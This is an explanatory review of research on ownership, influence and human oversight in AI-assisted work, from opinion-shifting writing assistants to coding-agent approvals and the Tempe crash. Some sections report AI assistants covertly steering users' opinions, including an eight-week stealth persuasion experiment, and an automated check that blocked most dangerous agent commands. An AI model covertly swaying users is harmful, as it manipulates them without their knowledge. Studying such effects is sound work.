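Whether people feel that AI-assisted work is their own may depend more on who directed it than on who wrote the words. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that did not (*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 2026). Respondents tended to feel that work was theirs when they had directed it, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten its output, but not when they had only approved it. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

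Being able to do the job alone did not explain the difference. Respondents said they could "definitely" have managed without AI on 42% of the tasks they owned, compared with 63% of those they disowned. Two people who could not draw had used AI to illustrate books they had long imagined, and felt strongly that the results were theirs. Many of the disowned tasks were routine emails or formatting that people were glad to hand over. People also disowned work they could not understand, such as software code they could not repair. Bad output sometimes strengthened people's sense of ownership, because rejecting it helped them work out what they wanted.

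The survey ran from 6 to 27 August 2026, and 52 of the 117 people who began it finished. The researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and the sample leaned towards highly educated people who used AI heavily. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the general public, but respondents' explanations are useful because they distinguish approving a result from directing the work.

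Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026, *PEERPEN*) built a tool that helps volunteers reply to people in online mental health communities, either by drafting a reply or by suggesting changes to one the volunteer has written. Fifteen people used it to answer real posts and then gave interviews. Their sense of ownership depended partly on how much text the AI supplied, but also on whether they had decided what to communicate and kept the final say over how to express it.

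Draxler's participants had a kind of final say because they chose from three postcards, but they had not decided what any of them would communicate. Deciding what to communicate resembles setting the aim of a decision. If authorship requires making that choice, feeling ownership of a text is not enough to make someone its author.

Kim and colleagues also describe how AI tools could harm people who do not use them. Participants expected that if the tools became common, readers would begin to doubt replies written without AI. In a peer-support community, this could weaken the trust that makes a reply from another person valuable.

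### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI assistant can also change what people think. In an experiment led by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Technology Networks reported that most did not notice the assistant's bias. The researchers repeated the experiment on another topic and again found that assistants swayed people.

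Newer work has similar findings when the assistant is biased. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in writing with AI, describes a separate 2026 experiment in which slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes, often without their recognising the influence. It also describes a German-language experiment from 2023 in which students' writing showed no gender bias after AI assistance. But the suggestions had no measurable bias either, so the students probably had no bias to pick up.

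Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined how the influence works. They interviewed 19 people immediately after each had written with a slanted assistant, replaying the session on screen as they talked. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment. The assistant suggested a continuation when a writer paused for about two seconds.

The assistant's suggestion usually arrived before the writer had finished thinking. Writers stopped looking for their own next idea and instead judged whether they agreed with the assistant's. If they broadly agreed, they often accepted it, then reworded it or added an example from their own lives. One participant had meant to concentrate on the benefits of social media, but the assistant supplied only criticisms, and the participant ended up writing about its harms, explaining that "no matter how negative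 the suggestions were, they weren't wrong".

The logs show the effect on a larger scale. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times the odds when Bhat and colleagues counted only words that people had typed themselves. These ratios probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continued the writer's own text and would suggest more about addiction to someone already writing about it. The difference between people with critical and favourable assistants is better evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote.

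A general-purpose model may also change the position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people without one. This result doesn't show that the writers themselves were neutral, since someone with a firm opinion may still hand in a neutral essay.

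A large field experiment suggests a limit on AI's influence in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued for eight weeks against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

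The secret arguments had little chance to have an effect, because after five weeks basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the people in that group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but the figure had reached only 60% by the end.

In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Participants whose chatbot presented social media favourably became more positive about it than those given a balanced account, by 0.17 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. Participants were conversing with the chatbot rather than drafting with it, but the results suggest that influence is more likely when the task itself raises the topic. For example, an officer who uses AI to draft a housing policy has to discuss housing in every session.

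### Why influenced writers still feel in control

Participants in the interviews by Bhat and colleagues felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One denied that the AI had influenced them and pointed to the suggestions they had turned down. The ability to reject suggestions gives a writer control over each sentence, but not over which ideas the assistant presents. Even a rejected suggestion can set the topic, as it did for participants who went on to argue against it.

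Influenced writers also have little to compare the result with, because they may never find out where their own thought would have led if a suggestion hadn't interrupted it. They then add their own memories and phrases to the AI's idea, which makes it feel more personal. The officer may have done this with "medical urgency" by recalling a sick child from an earlier case and writing that child's situation into the rule.

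People who have written their own draft may still prefer an AI's version. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues. An AI then wrote its own version from each person's rating of the issue, notes or full paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. In just over half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it expressed their opinion better.

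Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they read the AI-assisted version. Writers generally said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. But in a follow-up with 669 other writers, warnings that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it.

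This experiment measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers changed their minds. It also used people's own paragraphs as the standard, although some may have expressed a strong view weakly and found that the AI put it better. Even so, people approved text that gave readers an impression of them that many said they did not want. So when an officer sincerely says that a draft reflects their view, that is weak evidence that they have noticed how it differs from what they would have written.

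### How much control people say they want

Surveys of desired control measure preferences rather than experience. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They chose both samples to represent the Swiss population. For several uses of AI, respondents chose among human-only decisions, human decisions with AI assistance, AI decisions in which a person could intervene, and fully autonomous AI decisions.

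Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT's arrival making people more cautious, but other events in those 17 months may also have contributed. Even in 2023, only a minority wanted people to decide without AI. Opinions may have changed since.

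*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about their own jobs in the first half of 2025. Its "Human Agency Scale" has five levels, from tasks that AI does entirely by itself to tasks that depend on continuous human involvement. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted the middle level, an equal partnership with the AI. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

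The Swiss survey asked people mainly as members of the public whom AI decisions might affect, while the Stanford survey asked workers who might use AI, so their answers may differ. For example, the officer might welcome an equal partnership with the software while the two families want the officer to decide alone. The term "equal partnership" also doesn't specify who sets the aim and who only approves the result, a distinction that mattered a lot to the people in Wei's survey. And people who want control may not use it, as the many unedited paragraphs in Röttger's experiment suggest.

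### An author explains the paper on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors and reviewers to use AI for its 2027 edition, but every submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

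A clear explanation of a paper is better evidence of understanding than a name on the title page. It suggests that at least one author can give the reasons for the paper's claims, and it shows other researchers who is willing to defend the result in public. Requiring an explanation also avoids the difficulty of detecting AI text.

But one author's explanation does not show that the others understand the paper, or that the proof is correct. The author could memorize an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is necessary. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a proposal from theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and test how well the candidate understands them.

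Even a thorough interview would not establish where an idea came from or whether an AI had steered the author towards it. The people who wrote about social media with a slanted assistant generally understood and agreed with what they wrote, so many could probably have explained it well on video. The researchers detected the influence only by comparing groups who had written with different assistants or with none. The council could make a similar comparison by asking several officers to draft the points scale without AI and several others to use the software, then checking whether the second group gave illness more points.

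## Records of people working with AI

While the officer and the AI system drafted the allocation policy, the software logged what each of them wrote. Unlike short experiments, logs and other records of real work can show what people do over months when they have something of their own at stake. But most of these people were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so it is often hard to tell what the AI caused.

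### Tracing who shaped the goal

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoTrace, a tool that estimates from a log how much a person and an AI each contributed to their shared goal. CoTrace represents a goal as the outcome they want, such as an allocation policy, and a set of requirements that can be checked with a yes or no, such as "illness earns 35 points".

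Language models carry out the analysis. They split each message into small actions and label each action as shaping the goal, executing it, or neither. They then list the requirements and judge which actions influenced each one. Influence is direct if the action proposes or changes the requirement. It is indirect if the action only leads to the requirement, as when an AI's draft has a flaw and the person asks for a correction. The contribution of speaker p, acting in role ρ, to requirement r is

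M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum covers every action a that p took in that role. The influence score I is 4 or 5 for direct influence, 1 to 3 for indirect influence and 0 for none. CoTrace adds up these contributions across all the requirements for an outcome.

Suppose the officer complains that damp homes make children ill, and the system replies that the policy must give points for medical urgency. If the complaint scores 2 and the proposal scores 5, the officer did 29% of the shaping. If the complaint scores 3, the officer's share rises to 38%. The result depends on a points scale that the researchers chose. Important requirements also get no extra weight in the sum, so the layout of a letter can count for as much as the priority given to an illness.

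Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, models did 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping and nearly all the execution. They rarely set the overall outcome but contributed more of the detailed requirements, and in long conversations about data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than users did. The "medical urgency" case is similar, since the council set the aim and the system supplied the rule. A detail like that rule can decide who gets the flat, so even a small share of the goal-shaping may matter.

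Kim and colleagues also compared these chats with logs of people working with AI agents, which can use tools and act without sending a message first.

| Task | Requirements the AI created in chats | Requirements the AI created as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The CoTrace study concluded that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. However, CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states, so an agent that silently settles a question gets no credit for it. The study's simulations, in which language models played both user and assistant, are ambiguous for the same reason. When assistants had to send a message before using a tool, their share of the requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. The assistants may have shaped the goal more, or only announced choices they would otherwise have made silently.

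In other simulations, the assistant's share rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user could give vague instructions, and to 51% when the user could ask open questions such as "could you look into those topics?" The number of requirements in a session barely correlated with the quality of the result.

Ten frequent AI users then planned a trip with an AI and rated each side's contribution before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their average rating of how much of the work they had done fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their average rating of how much they had shaped the goal rose by only 0.2 points, although individual ratings moved up or down by 1 point on average. The analysis therefore changed people's views of who did the work more consistently than their views of who shaped the goal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on screen may have anchored the second ratings.

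One participant objected that the tool "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items". That work matters for authorship, but a log may not record it. In another test, two graduate students used CoTrace to review the same student's conversations with an AI. One gave the student's assignment 0 and the other left its score at 100, so knowing how much the AI contributed did not make them agree on how much help was acceptable.

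Reliance on a language model as judge is a further weakness. One of the researchers checked samples of the judge's output and accepted 92% to 97% of it, but this check could not reveal influences the judge had missed. A much smaller model traced 77% of requirements to the AI, compared with 37% for the main judge, although larger models agreed with the main judge more closely. Kim and colleagues also added random errors to up to 30% of the labels, and their main findings nearly always held, but this test does not cover errors that consistently favour one side.

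### What developers check

Software developers now do much of their work through agents that edit files and run commands. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee these agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of them worked at the researchers' company.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. Some set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Developers also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones that they could test. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly, and did most of their checking afterwards. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, whereas another let the agent "run wild"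 on prototypes.

Developers used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary when there is more work than anyone can check in full. The last one is the most worrying. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Reviewing every line does little good if the reviewer cannot recognise a mistake. The interviews do not show how often the shortcuts let errors through.

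In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and distinguished reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions. Code review can miss an action such as a command that deletes data, which may leave no trace in the finished code. Even among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could be due to chance.

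Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This does not show that awareness makes people less careful, because people who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. However, a gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

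### How often people approve and interrupt

Company logs record what users did, so they don't depend on users' memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

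Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching and intervening when necessary ("on the loop"). The logs are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Also, not every interruption is an act of oversight, since about 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

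Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so in an experiment the company sent each of 1,053 paid testers one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

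An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, because testers caught just six dangerous commands that the check had allowed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published these results to support making the check the default. Willison, a software developer, accepts that constant requests wear people out but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

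The rejected plans suggest that people take more care when deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan. This resembles the division of labour in the CoTrace study, though again a language model did the classifying.

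Outside researchers have fewer records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work or corrected it after about 46% of prompts and interrupted in roughly 4% to 5% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Anthropic had found instead that its agent asked questions more often than users interrupted. The two studies drew on different users and classified events differently, so neither establishes how often coding agents in general ask for help.

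These users made frequent corrections, but that does not ensure they caught the most serious problems. When agents wrote nearly all the code, it introduced 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. The agents may have written worse code, the users may have checked it less, or people may have chosen to work this way on different kinds of projects.

### Doctors working without their usual AI

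Routine use of AI might also affect how well people work without it. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study that compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced.

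According to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly decided which of the later examinations would use AI, which makes it less likely that doctors kept the easier cases for themselves. But the study had no comparison group of similar doctors working without AI over the same period, so the fall in detection could also reflect the season, a change in the patients or some other trend. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but centres that had an unusually good first three months would tend to fall back anyway.

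Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to the software's prompts may search less attentively without them, and might recover quickly after a reminder. The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, which suggests an effect on doctors' "behaviour". *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

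A council could avoid some of these problems by introducing its ranking software in a few randomly chosen offices first. It could then compare how well officers in both groups handle files without the software.

### Denials signed in seconds

Some records become public only because someone leaks them or an accident leads to an investigation. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, reported on internal documents from the health insurer Cigna. The company's software checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for a given test or procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software flagged the claim, and a company doctor signed the denial.

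Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they signed denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Patients sued in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Since January 2025, a California law has required a qualified professional to consider the patient's own circumstances before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary.

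The timing is strong evidence that the doctors did not weigh individual cases, but it does not show how many of the denials were wrong. The company still had control, since somebody at Cigna had approved the list and could have changed it, and that person may well be responsible. The doctors' signatures made it look as if a physician had considered each patient. Uber's reviews of its drivers gave a similar impression before a Dutch court found them largely symbolic. No laboratory experiment could have uncovered this at Cigna, because the company had built the speed into the job.

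### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to supervise the car and had been looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from video and the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to prevent needless braking, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The company had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and had recently reduced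 the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed were weak regulation by Arizona, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Uber's safety culture, which included poor supervision of operators.

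Uber suspended its tests and settled with members of Herzberg's family. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It sold its self-driving division in 2020. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

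The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. An overseer with limited control can protect the company behind the system by taking the blame.

Vasquez only partly fits the description. She deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she had a working brake and time to use it. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people predictably fail at, and had removed safeguards that might have made up for a lapse. The criminal case dealt with her failure, while Uber's choices were left to the safety board, which cannot punish anyone.

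The records of this crash are unusually detailed, but they don't show how often operators in other test cars looked away without consequence, or whether a second operator would have prevented this death. An officer with ninety seconds per file could end up in a similar position to Vasquez. If a family wrongly lost a flat, the log would show the officer's name on the offer, but it would show who had set the ninety-second limit only if the council had recorded that too.
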